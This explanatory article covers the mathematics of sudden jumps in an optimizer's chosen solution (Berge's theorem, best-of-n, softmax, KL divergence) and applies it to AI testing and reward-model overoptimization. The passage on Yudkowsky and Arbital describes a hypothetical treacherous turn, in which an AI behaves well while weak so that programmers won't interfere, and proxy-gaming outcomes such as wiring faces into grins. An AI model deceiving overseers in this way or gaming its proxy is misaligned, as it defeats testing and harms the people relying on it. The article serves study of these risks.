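# Jumps in the best solution as optimization power grows smoothly

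## Objectives, best solutions and what it means to search harder

An optimizer is any process that selects solutions for their score on a numerical objective, such as a person comparing routes, a program fitting a curve, or the training of a neural network. An optimizer with slightly more power often finds a slightly better version of the same solution. But when an objective has several separate peaks, a small gain in power can shift the choice from one peak to a distant one, and the new solution may have little in common with the old. These jumps matter most when the objective is only a proxy for what people want, because the new solution may score a little higher on the proxy but be far worse at giving them what they want.

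Cotton-Barratt (2022) gives an example in *Don't Over-Optimize Things*. Alice, an executive running late for a meeting at a hotel in a nearby city, asks her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. She expects him to choose between a taxi, which takes about 90 minutes, and a train, which takes about 100 including the wait and the travel at each end. Bob keeps looking and finds a helicopter that could land on the hotel roof in 65 minutes and a driver willing to break the speed limit who could make the trip in 60. Having that driver take Alice to the helipad and flying her from there would take 57. Bob ends up considering a private jet that takes off from the street outside, with Alice jumping out over the hotel strapped to a skydiving instructor.

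Travel time is the *proxy* here, the objective Bob uses to score the options. The *true value* of an option is how good it is by the standard behind the proxy, which for Alice includes arriving alive, within the law and fit for a meeting. The *best solution* is the option with the highest proxy score (here, the shortest time), and that score is the *best score*. As Bob's list lengthens, the best time improves from 90 to 65 to 60 to 57 minutes, while the best solution changes from a taxi to a helicopter to a speeding car and back to a helicopter. The true value of the best solution gets worse. Cotton-Barratt attributes this to Bob's imperfect grasp of the purpose, and adds that taxis and trains come to mind first because they are common, and are common because they are usually good choices. A short search therefore favors options that are usually good, even though nobody wrote this into the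 objective, and a long search loses that advantage.

Developers of language models also have a goal and a proxy for it. They want helpful and accurate answers, but careful human checking is slow and expensive. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes, they usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the proxy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training models with human feedback, mentions wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

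### Peaks and basins

We can picture the objective as a landscape in which each location is a solution and the height is its score. A *local optimum* is a solution with no higher-scoring solution nearby, and a *global optimum* is one with no higher-scoring solution anywhere. A *basin* is the region around a local optimum from which small improving steps lead to that optimum. In Alice's case, the car journeys form one basin and the flights another, because Bob can improve a taxi ride street by street, but no series of small improvements turns it into a flight.

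Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization* that every local optimum of a convex problem is also global, so a search has no lesser peaks to get stuck on. They write their problems as minimization. For maximization, a problem is convex when the straight line between any two options stays inside the set of options, and the graph of the objective never dips below the straight line joining any two of its points. To see why a local peak must be global, suppose x is a local peak and some distant y is higher. Every point after x on the straight line to y then scores higher than x, including points right next to x, which contradicts x being a local peak.

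Without convexity, there is no such guarantee. One of Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples, with its sign flipped for maximization, is the function 3x − x³. It has a local peak of height 2 at x = 1, whose basin is everything to the right of x = −1. To the left of −1 the function rises again, reaching 18 at x = −3. If the options run from −3 to 2, the best solution is −3, at the edge of that range. A climber who starts at 0 and takes only small uphill steps stops at 1.

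### Three ways to search harder

*Optimization power* is how strongly a process selects for high scores. It can grow smoothly in at least three ways, and writers do not always say which they mean.

New knowledge and new equipment can both enlarge the option space, which is the set of solutions that the optimizer can find and carry out. Bob's choices changed when it occurred to him that helicopters exist, and they would have changed in the same way if the firm had bought one.

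An optimizer can also search more of a fixed option space. In the standard model, *best-of-n*, the optimizer draws n solutions at random from a *base distribution* (the distribution of solutions before any selection for the proxy) and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For a language model, the base distribution is the distribution of the model's replies to a given prompt, and n is the number of replies drawn.

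An optimizer can also search harder by becoming less random. A softmax rule picks each solution with a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(β × score). β is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics, where higher temperatures mean more disorder. At β = 0 the rule reproduces the base distribution, and as β rises, probability concentrates on the best solution. Between two solutions with equal base probability and scores that differ by 1, the rule picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 95% at β = 3 and 99.3% at β = 5.

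Treating these ways of searching harder as equivalent leads to mistakes. A wider option space can contain solutions that had zero probability under the old base distribution, and neither sampling more from that distribution nor cooling it can produce them. Best-of-n and softmax also differ. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the candidates, so stretching all the scores changes nothing, whereas under softmax doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Suppose one candidate in a million scores 20 points above the rest, which all tie. Best-of-1,000 will pick it in about one run in a thousand. Softmax at β = 1 multiplies its odds by about 485 million and picks it 99.8% of the time. If the lead is only 5 points, the softmax figure falls to about 0.015%, while the best-of-1,000 figure stays the same.

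*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a sampler that includes both the base distribution and ordinary best-of-n as special cases.

### Best-of-n and the KL divergence

OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, its web-browsing question answerer, using best-of-n to pick from 64 answers outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher-scoring outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that when success means winning head-to-head comparisons, best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible among methods that only draw samples and score them.

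Researchers measure how far selection has shifted the distribution of solutions with the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). They divide each solution's probability after selection by its probability before, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average the result over the solutions that selection produces. The KL divergence is measured in nats, and zero nats means the distribution hasn't changed. Keeping only outputs from the top tenth of the base distribution gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

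Best-of-10 is a slightly softer filter than that, since the best of ten draws sometimes falls outside the top tenth. The standard expression for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and it follows in a few lines. Replace each candidate's score by its percentile u in the base distribution, a number that falls evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 before selection, so the KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under the new density ln u averages −1/n, which gives the expression above. It comes to 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. A hundredfold increase in sampling buys about four and a half nats, and reaching 10 nats takes n of about 60,000.

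For years, papers treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin with heads scoring 1 and tails 0. Best-of-n returns heads with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its KL divergence from the original coin can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the value when heads is certain. At n = 10 the true divergence is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. At n = 1,000 the formula is too high by more than 5 nats.

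The formula becomes inaccurate when the same output turns up several times among the n draws, because further draws then add little. According to Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, the formula is exact if no two outputs share a score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution, so that exact repeats never happen. Real text doesn't fully meet these conditions. Long text comes close, but the formula is useless for yes-or-no questions. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest single output. If no answer has more than a one-in-a-billion chance, the formula at n = 1,000 is off by at most 0.002 nats.

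The KL divergence also connects softmax to reinforcement learning. Developers often train a model to maximize its average score minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the base distribution. Mroueh notes that the exact solution is the softmax rule, with a penalty weight of 1/β. So weakening the penalty has the same effect as raising β, at least if training finds the exact solution.

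Nats don't measure optimization power on the same scale for every method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against reward models using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar effect. They advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Training can change a model in ways that raise the KL divergence but affect neither the proxy nor the true value, while a tiny, well-aimed change can transform behavior and add very few nats. A figure like "10 nats" therefore means little unless one knows how the optimizer changed the model.

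### Why the question is asked

Interest in sudden changes in the best solution comes largely from an argument about testing AI. Optimists say engineers can test a system in a constrained setting and release it only if it behaves well, which John Danaher has called the safety test objection to catastrophe scenarios. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, answers that a weak optimizer can behave well because it is weak.

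Yudkowsky's standard example is based on a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then using the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky simplified this to a machine that maximizes smiles. While the machine is weak, it can make people smile only by doing things they like. A more capable machine could also use drugs, stretch mouths into shape with steel fingers, and eventually make vast numbers of molecule-sized smiley faces. In a 2006 email to Hibbard headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky pointed out that training would never correct the last of these, because the system can't build such things while it is still weak and so is never penalized for them.

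Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine would easily tell a molecular smiley from a real smile. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the problem remains even if the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's on every human face. For a machine with enough power, the easiest way to get genuine human smiles might be to wire real faces into a permanent grin. This version of the argument is stronger because it holds even if the machine recognizes smiles correctly, as long as smiles can occur without what people wanted from them.

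Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page on a wiki that carried much of Yudkowsky's work, puts the point semi-formally. Let V be true value, set to 0 for the outcome in which nobody runs the AI at all, and let U be the AI's own objective, which plays the part of the proxy. A policy is a complete plan of action. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies that the AI can understand and invent at an early time t, and Π₂ is the wider set at a later time u. Write π₁ for the policy with the highest expected U that the AI can find in Π₁, and π₂ for its counterpart in Π₂. The page's "more options, more problems" case is then

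E[V | π₁] > 0 at time t, and E[V | π₂] < 0 at time u.

The objective U is the same in both lines. There is no deception, because at time t both the programmers and the AI expect a good outcome. Arbital uses the term *treacherous turn* only for cases where the AI already expects a bad outcome at time t and behaves well so that the programmers won't interfere. *Context change* covers both cases. In the terms used above, the formula mixes two kinds of power, because the AI at time u has more policies open to it and may also be better at searching through them.

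The inequalities define a situation but don't show that it is likely. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the claim in *Edge instantiation* (2016) that for most objectives people might write down, the maximum lies at an extreme edge of the solution space, as it did for 3x − x³. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the reason, which is that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every feature the objective ignores to an extreme as well. For example, producing the largest possible number of smiles requires making each smile as small as possible. On this view, the odd result does not come from vague wording, and a wider option space makes it worse by moving the edges further out. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* adds that searching for high U also means searching for places where U overstates V.

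Yudkowsky expects simple patches to fail. For example, an agent told to fill a cauldron could get full marks for four buckets of water, so that flooding the room earns nothing extra. It can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep pouring in case something goes wrong. He presents his expectation as a hypothesis and supports it with examples. It also relies on his stated assumption that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full.

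The two inequalities compare a narrow option space with a wide one, but they don't determine what happens in between. If true value declines gradually as the options widen, people running tests along the way have a chance to notice and stop. If it drops all at once, the last test before the drop may look as good as all the earlier ones. The question is therefore whether behavior must change in small steps when optimization power grows in steps as small as we like, such as one more option, one more candidate or a slightly higher β. Behavior here means the solution the optimizer picks, or the probabilities with which it picks among solutions.

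## Why the best solution can jump while the best score rises smoothly

Behavior can jump even if the optimizer always finds the best solution and never misjudges a score. Suppose it has two plans, and let t be its capability, meaning how well it can carry them out. Plan A scores 10 + t on the proxy, and plan B scores 4 + 2t. A's true value equals its score, but B's is −50 whatever t is. For the machine that maximizes smiles, plan A could be doing things people enjoy, and plan B could be forcing their faces into a grin, which a clumsy machine does badly and a skilled one does well. The optimizer knows both plans from the start, so only t changes.

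At t = 5, plan A scores 15 and plan B scores 14. Both score 16 at t = 6, and at t = 7 A scores 17 and B scores 18. The best score therefore rises from 15 to 16 to 18. The true value of the chosen plan rises from 15 towards 16, then drops to −50 as soon as t passes 6. Taking smaller steps in t doesn't shrink the drop. Between t = 5.99 and t = 6.01, the best score rises by 0.03 and the true value falls by 65.99. Between t = 5.999 and t = 6.001, the rise is 0.003 and the fall is 65.999.

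The tie at t = 6 is a *Maxwell point*, a parameter value at which two separate basins tie for the best score. (With only two plans, each forms its own basin.) The best score doesn't jump at this point; only its slope changes, from 1 to 2. Even the change in slope can be small. If B scored 9.94 + 1.01t instead, still with a true value of −50, it would also tie with A at t = 6 and would lead by 17.01 to 17 at t = 7. The slope would change by only 0.01, but the true value would fall just as far as before. The change in slope depends only on how fast the two scores grow, not on any other difference between the plans.

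Arbital's two inequalities both hold here, since the true value is positive at t = 5 and negative at t = 7. An engineer who tests the system at t = 5, 5.5, 5.9 and 5.99 measures true values of 15, 15.5, 15.9 and 15.99, a steady improvement with no partial failure. Just past the switch, B's proxy score is only slightly higher than A's, so an optimizer willing to give up 0.01 points of proxy score could stay with A at t = 6.01. The amount it must give up to stay with A grows by one point with each further unit of t.

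### Berge's maximum theorem

The mathematician Claude Berge proved the general result in 1959. Write f(x, t) for the proxy score of option x at parameter value t, and F(t) for the option space at t. The best score v and the set of best solutions S are then

v(t) = max { f(x, t) : x in F(t) }

S(t) = { x in F(t) : f(x, t) = v(t) }

S(t) usually has one member, but it has more when options tie. The theorem requires f to be continuous, and F to vary continuously with t and have compact, nonempty values. Then v is continuous, and S(t) is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous. *Continuity of Parametric Optima for Possibly Discontinuous Functions and Noncompact Decision Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Kraemer, 2021) gives the same theorem for minimization, using "semicontinuous" instead of "hemicontinuous".

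When each option is a finite list of numbers, a set of options is *compact* if it is closed and bounded. A sequence of better and better options then can't run off to infinity or approach a limit outside the set. F varies continuously if a small change in t doesn't add options far from all the existing ones or remove options without leaving close substitutes. The theorem still applies when the options form two separate pieces, as long as neither piece appears or vanishes suddenly.

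*Upper hemicontinuity* is the weak part of the conclusion. It means that if an open region contains all of S(t), it also contains all the best solutions at every parameter value close enough to t. *Lower hemicontinuity* would mean that if an open region contains even one member of S(t), it also contains a best solution at every parameter value close enough to t. The two-plan example is upper but not lower hemicontinuous. S is {A} below t = 6, {A, B} at 6 and {B} above 6. An open region around both plans contains the best solution on either side of the tie, but a region around A alone contains a best solution at t = 6 and none at t = 6.01. The set of best solutions can therefore gain a distant member at a tie and lose its old member immediately afterwards.

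The best score can't jump when the options themselves stay fixed. Suppose a small change in t moves no option's score by more than 0.01. The option that was best before the change still scores within 0.01 of the old best score, so the new best score can't be more than 0.01 lower. No option started above the old best score, so the new best score can't be more than 0.01 higher.

The theorem also implies that, under Berge's conditions, the best solution can jump only where options tie for best. If there is exactly one best solution at every parameter value in some interval, upper hemicontinuity reduces to ordinary continuity, so the best solution changes continuously. A strongly concave objective on a fixed convex option space guarantees this uniqueness. An option that is well behind also can't take the lead immediately. If no option's score changes by more than L per unit of t, an option that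 trails by g needs at least g/(2L) units of t to catch up. In the example, L is 2 and B trails by 1 at t = 5, so B can't take the lead before t = 5.25. The actual switch comes later because A's score is also rising.

Without compactness, even the best score can jump. *Lectures on Parametric Optimization* (Still, 2018) gives an example that, with its sign flipped for maximization, has the score t·x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ can be any non-negative numbers. The best score is 0 when t is zero or negative. For any positive t, the optimizer can raise the score without limit by increasing x₁, so the best score jumps to infinity and no best solution exists. The objective is continuous and the set of options never changes, but that set is unbounded and therefore not compact.

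If we cap x₁ at a million, the theorem applies again. The best score is then a million times t, which is continuous, with no sudden step, but already reaches 1,000 at t = 0.001. So a continuous best score can still rise very fast.

### The best score as an upper envelope

When there are more than two plans, we can group them by basin. Each basin's best score follows a curve as t varies, and the overall best score at each t is the height of the highest curve. Mathematicians call this the *upper envelope* of the curves. The best solution switches basins where the two highest curves cross. Both curves have the same height there, so the best score doesn't jump, however far apart the two basins are.

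The slope of the envelope follows a rule called the envelope theorem. Where v has a derivative, and the leading option's score also has one with respect to t, the two are equal:

v′(t) = ∂f/∂t, evaluated at the best solution x.

The derivative on the right holds x fixed. The best solution may shift as t changes, but the shift adds nothing to the slope of the best score. In a smooth landscape, this is because the ground is level at the top of a peak, so a small sideways step barely changes the height. Older versions of the theorem relied on convexity and this kind of smoothness. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) proved that the formula holds for any set of options, wherever the best score is differentiable. It therefore applies to a list of just two plans, where the slope is 1 while A leads and 2 while B leads. We can use these slopes to rebuild the best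 score across the switch. Starting from 15 at t = 5, one unit of t at slope 1 and one at slope 2 give 18 at t = 7.

The function v has no derivative at the tie, because its slope differs on the two sides. If the option space is fixed and compact and the scores vary smoothly with t, Danskin's theorem says that the slope of v just before the tie is the smallest among the tied options, and the slope just after is the largest. The slope can therefore only go up at a switch, since an option that takes the lead must be gaining on the one it replaces. Someone who tracks only the proxy sees progress speed up slightly when the true value collapses.

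### Convex problems can jump too

Convexity guarantees that every local optimum is global, but it doesn't rule out jumps, as a small linear program from Still shows. With the sign flipped again, the optimizer maximizes t·x₁ − x₂ over a square on which x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1. It always sets x₂ to −1, and it sets x₁ to −1 if t is negative and to 1 if t is positive. The best solution therefore jumps from one corner of the square to another as t passes zero, while the best score, 1 + |t|, is continuous with a kink at zero.

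At t = 0, every point on the edge between the two corners also scores exactly 1. This has to happen in a convex problem, because points on the straight line between two tied best solutions score at least as much as those solutions, and nothing can score more than the best. Near the switch, the points on the edge nearly tie. At t = 0.01, the new corner scores 1.01, the old corner 0.99 and the midpoint 1.00. An optimizer that accepts any score within 0.02 of the best can move along the edge from one corner to the other, and people watching it can inspect the solutions on the way.

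Without convexity, the solutions between the two corners may no longer tie with them. For example, we can add the term 100(x₁² − 1) to the score. This term is zero at both corners, so their scores don't change, but it is negative between them. The best solution still switches at t = 0, and the best score is still 1 + |t|. But at t = 0 only the two corners now tie, and the midpoint between them scores −99. The two problems have the same best score at every t, so you can't tell from the best score alone whether good intermediate solutions exist. An optimizer that climbs in small steps might never cross the low-scoring region, but one that always finds the best solution switches as soon as t passes 0.

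### When new options appear

So far the set of options has stayed the same while their scores have changed. When the set grows, the effect on the best score depends on how the set grows.

One way to add options gradually is to move the boundary of their range outwards. Suppose the score is 3x − x³, which has a local peak of height 2 at x = 1, and the options run from −b to 2. When b is 1.9, the left edge scores about 1.16, so the peak at x = 1 is still the best solution. At b = 2 the edge scores 2 and ties with the peak. At b = 2.1 the edge scores 2.96, so the best solution has jumped about three units left to −2.1, across a valley where the score falls to −2. The best score doesn't jump, because each small extension of the range adds only options that resemble ones already there. It stays at 2 as b grows from 1 to 2, so someone who tracked it could conclude that extra options make no difference.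 Past b = 2 it starts to rise at about 9 points per unit of b.

A group of options can also appear some distance from all the others. In an example from Still, we can picture the options as the points in a body of water, where t is the water level. The water lies in a valley with two hollows, a deeper one with its bottom at x₁ = −2 and a shallower one with its bottom at x₁ = 1. While t is below zero, there is a single pool in the deeper hollow. When t reaches zero, a new option appears at the bottom of the shallower hollow, with dry land between it and the pool. Still uses the example in the other direction, to show that part of an option space can vanish after a small change in t.

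Suppose the score is x₁, so that points further to the right are better. Just before the level reaches zero, the best option is the right-hand shore of the pool, at x₁ ≈ −0.61. At zero, the best option is the new drop, at x₁ = 1, so this time the best score itself jumps, by about 1.61. Berge's theorem doesn't apply because the option space doesn't vary continuously at t = 0.

Feinberg and colleagues give separate conditions for the two halves of the best score's continuity. For maximization, the best score at parameter values near t can't be much lower than at t if every option available at t has close substitutes at those nearby values. It can't be much higher if the option sets are compact and every option available nearby is close to some option available at t. The first condition fails at level zero because the drop at x₁ = 1 has no close substitute at any level below zero, and the best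 score just below zero is in fact much lower.

New options don't always make the best score jump. If the score were −x₁, the best option would be the left-hand shore of the pool, and the new drop wouldn't change that. A new option raises the best score only if it scores higher than the best option already available, and the best score rises by the difference. In Bob's search, the helicopter cut the best time by 25 minutes, but later combining it with the speeding driver saved only 3 more.

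The two-plan example shows how different the two cases look to someone who sees only the score. Suppose the plans are the same as before, except that B needs a tool that becomes available at t = 8.

| t | Best score, B always available | True value | Best score, B available from t = 8 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 or −50 (tie) | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 18 | −50 | 17 | 17 |
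| 7.9 | 19.8 | −50 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 8 | 20 | −50 | 20 | −50 |
| 9 | 22 | −50 | 22 | −50 |

If B is always available, the score bends at t = 6 and the observer has little reason to look closer. If B arrives at t = 8, the score steps up by 2, which is a reason to check what the optimizer is now doing. But the step is a poor guide to the harm. If B had arrived at t = 6.1, the step would have been only 0.1, with the same collapse in true value. If B had arrived at t = 3, when it still scored lower, there would have been no step, only the bend at t = 6. A harmless discovery, such as a faster train, also produces a step.

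An observer who can score the runners-up can sometimes predict the switch. If B is available all along, it trails by 2 at t = 4 and by 1 at t = 5, and a straight line through those gaps predicts the switch at t = 6. If B needs a tool that nobody has thought of yet, the observer can't score it and so can't make this prediction.

### How often a longer list changes the winner

These examples show that a slightly larger option space can change the best solution. To estimate how often it does, we can start with the simplest assumption, that the options have no structure. No two scores tie, and the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning the same scores are equally likely to turn up in any order. The optimizer checks every option on a growing list.

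Suppose a list of n options doubles. Each of the 2n options is equally likely to be the best, and n of them are new, so the best one is new with probability 1/2. After a tenfold increase the probability is 9/10, and after a 1% increase it is about 1%. By the same symmetry, when options are added one at a time, the k-th is the best so far with probability 1/k. *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (Srivastava and Lakshminarayan, 2015) points out that this holds for any distribution of scores.

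Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of leaders, counting the first option as a leader. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) gives this number as ln N + 0.577 for a long list of N options. That is about 14.4 leaders in the first million options and 28.2 in the first trillion. The expected number of changes of leader between n = 10⁶ and n = 10¹² is therefore about 13.8, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. Changes become rarer per added option, but each doubling of the list brings 0.69 expected changes, whether it starts from a thousand options or a trillion.

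The best score may barely rise while the best option keeps changing. If scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n options averages n/(n + 1). At a million options it is already within about one millionth of the maximum, so the 13.8 later changes together add only about a millionth. If the scores instead have a heavy upper tail, with one option in a thousand scoring above 1,000, one in a million above a million, and so on, the typical best score rises a millionfold over the same stretch, but the expected number of changes is still 13.8. Godrèche and colleagues picture the best score over time as a staircase. The distribution of scores determines the height of the steps but not how many there are.

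This baseline is weaker for real options because the order in which they are tried is usually related to how good they are. People tend to try promising ideas first, which makes later options less likely to win. If each new option has half an old option's chance of being the best, doubling the list changes the leader with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. Later options can also be more likely to win, because a new technology may bring options that score higher than any before it.

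The other feature is similarity between options. A change in the best option matters little if the new one is a close copy of the old one. If someone doubles a list by adding a slightly altered copy of every option, the best option may well be new, but it will almost always belong to the same basin as before. Large jumps therefore depend on how many new kinds of option appear. Suppose a list doubles from a million to two million options, but the number of kinds grows only from 1,000 to 1,100. The best option then belongs to a new kind with probability 1/11, provided that the kinds are exchangeable and that the optimizer has already found the best option of each old kind.

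Godrèche and colleagues work out an extreme case of similarity, the random walk, in which each score equals the previous one plus a random step that is as likely to go up as down. A million options then produce about 1,130 leaders on average instead of 14. Half of these leaders lose their place to the next option, so many of the changes are moves to an immediate neighbor. But about one leader in eighteen stays ahead for more than 100 further options, so the first million options still include about 60 long moves. Over larger stretches, the probability of a new leader is only a little below the baseline. It is still 1/2 when the list doubles, and it falls from 0.90 to about 0.80 when the list grows tenfold, by the arcsine law for random walks.

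If only options near each other on a long list are similar, Godrèche and colleagues expect the record counts to behave much as they do for independent scores. So similarity has to extend across the whole list to change the counts much. Srivastava and Lakshminarayan note that the number of records can be used to detect correlations directly, because the expected count for independent scores doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. If developers log each change of leader during a long search and find many more than ln N, neighboring options are probably similar, or later options are systematically better.

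### Berge's theorem applied to language-model rewards

The parameter in Berge's theorem can be anything that changes the scores, including an edit to the objective itself. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses the theorem to study how a language model's best behavior changes when developers alter its reward slightly. It assumes that training finds the optimal policy, so the strength of the search stays fixed while the reward varies. The results show that small changes to a proxy can cause large changes in behavior, but they don't cover the effect of a stronger optimizer pursuing the same proxy.

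Xu treats each next word, or piece of a word, as an action, and scores it by the total reward it leads to, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Changing each reward by at most ε changes each action's best achievable total by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, that limit is 0.01. But the set of best actions is only upper hemicontinuous, so it can shrink suddenly. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either of them the only best action. Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. With ten tied actions, a tiny change can move the probability of one of them from 10% to 100%.

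In the two-plan example a tie occurs at a single value of t, but Xu argues that ties are common in language. Several wordings are often equally good, and a reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to every way of reaching the right answer. A small bonus for a certain format or a small penalty for length then determines which of them scores highest. Developers can exploit this sensitivity, and Xu describes such bonuses as tie-breakers.

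Xu also reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training used separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Two versions differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, yet they performed very differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks. A third version used the original rewards but left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, and its results also changed substantially.

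This fits the theory but is weak evidence for a jump. Comparing two versions of a reward can show that behavior is sensitive to the reward, but telling a jump from a steep slope would require a series of smaller and smaller changes. Xu also acknowledges that real training is noisy and results vary from run to run, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

Xu proves that the jump disappears if training also rewards randomness through an entropy bonus with weight α. The best policy is then a softmax rule, with α in the role of 1/β. When the rewards change by at most ε, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is at most 5 percentage points. Lowering α to 0.001 raises the bound to 500 percentage points, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 100. The policy still varies continuously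 with the reward, but as the optimizer becomes less random, smaller changes in the reward are enough to change its behavior drastically.

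## How sampling turns the jump into a steep rise

Xu's entropy bonus replaces a jump with a steep slope by making the optimizer choose at random. Most real search is already random. For example, a language model that drafts a thousand replies may not produce the highest-scoring kind, but each extra draft slightly raises the chance that it will. The probability of landing in each basin therefore changes smoothly with optimization power, though a steeper change is harder to catch in time.

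Suppose there are two basins, a common one that holds almost all of the base distribution and a rare one with base probability p. Every solution in the rare basin has a higher proxy score than every solution in the common one, but the rare basin's true value is much lower. An exact optimizer would always choose the rare basin.

### Drawing more candidates

Best-of-n stays in the common basin only if all n draws miss the rare one. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so best-of-n picks the rare basin with probability

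1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the probability of at least one success in n draws is 0.1% at n = 1,000, 9.5% at 100,000, 63% at a million and 99.995% at ten million. The probability rises without a jump because one more draw never adds more than p. Raising it from 1% to 99% means increasing n from about 10,050 to about 4.6 million, which is a factor of 458, or nearly nine doublings.

The factor of 458 is the same for every small p. A basin with a base probability of one in a billion takes over only when n is a thousand times larger, but the changeover is just as gradual. Developers who double n between tests would therefore run eight or nine tests while the rare basin goes from very unlikely to nearly certain to be found.

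Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a basin that leads by 0.001 points takes over at the same n as one that leads by 1,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, prove a more general limit on what can be learned from a small n. Suppose two situations differ in true value only among the top fraction δ of proxy scores. Their average true values under best-of-n then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of true values. For the top millionth and n = 1,000, that is 0.1% of the range, so the average would look almost the same whether those top candidates were excellent or disastrous. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates scored, although a long run of clean tests does put an upper limit on p.

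### Lowering the randomness

Under the softmax rule the size of the lead does matter. Call it D, and suppose for now that all solutions in the same basin score the same. The odds of the rare basin against the common one are

p/(1 − p) × exp(βD)

and they are even when

β = ln((1 − p)/p)/D

Raising the probability from 1% to 99% means raising the odds from 1:99 to 99:1, so βD has to rise by 2 ln 99, or 9.19. The switch therefore has a width of 9.19/D in β, whatever the value of p. The switch to a rarer basin happens at a larger β, so it is sharper relative to the β already covered.

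With D = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the switch comes at β = 13.8. The probability of the rare basin rises from 1% at β = 9.2 to 99% at β = 18.4, so the width of the rise is 67% of the switch point. With p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the switch comes at β = 230.3 and the same rise runs from 225.7 to 234.9, so its width is only 4% of the switch point.

Probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ are ordinary for language models. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, even if nobody could ever find that text by sampling. A particular reply of 100 words has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if each word has one chance in ten of following the previous ones. (A basin usually contains many such replies, so its total probability is higher.)

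At a fraction f of the switch point, a developer sees the rare basin with odds of about p to the power 1 − f. Halfway to the switch, the odds are one in a thousand for p = 10⁻⁶ but one in 10⁵⁰ for p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At 90% of the switch point, the probability is 20% for p = 10⁻⁶ and about one in ten billion for p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Best-of-n follows the same rule if we measure progress by ln n instead of n. At n = 1,000, ln n is half of ln 1,000,000, and the probability of the one-in-a-million basin is again about 0.1%. Whether a switch looks sharp therefore depends on the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, the best-of-n switch is ln 458, or about 6.1, wide. That is 44% of the distance from n = 1 to the switch for p = 10⁻⁶, but under 3% for p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nobody can draw 10¹⁰⁰ replies, so the second case can't arise with best-of-n. Training with a weak KL penalty, which corresponds to a high β, can in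 principle reach solutions this rare.

The rest of the difference between the two methods comes from the size of the lead, which affects only softmax. If we replace every score with its percentile in the base distribution, the rare basin can no longer lead by a wide margin. Under softmax it then takes over when β is around 1/p, and raising its probability from 1% to 99% requires a 458-fold increase in β, the same factor as for n.

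### The link to freezing water

Taking logarithms shows why softmax produces a switch at all. The weight of a basin under softmax is its base probability times exp(β × score), and the logarithm of that weight is

ln(base probability) + β × score

For each basin, this is a straight line in β. The rare basin's line starts far lower but rises faster. This is the two-plan example with β in place of t, and the lines cross at a Maxwell point for the combined quantity.

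Physicists divide the same quantity by −β and call the result the free energy. Low energy corresponds to a high score, and the number of ways to arrange the molecules corresponds to base probability. Liquid water has many more arrangements than ice, but ice has lower energy. At high temperatures (low β), the number of arrangements matters more and water stays liquid. As the temperature falls, energy matters more, and at 0 °C the two phases have equal free energy. In a *first-order phase transition* like this one, the free energy is continuous but its slope isn't, so the energy and density jump.

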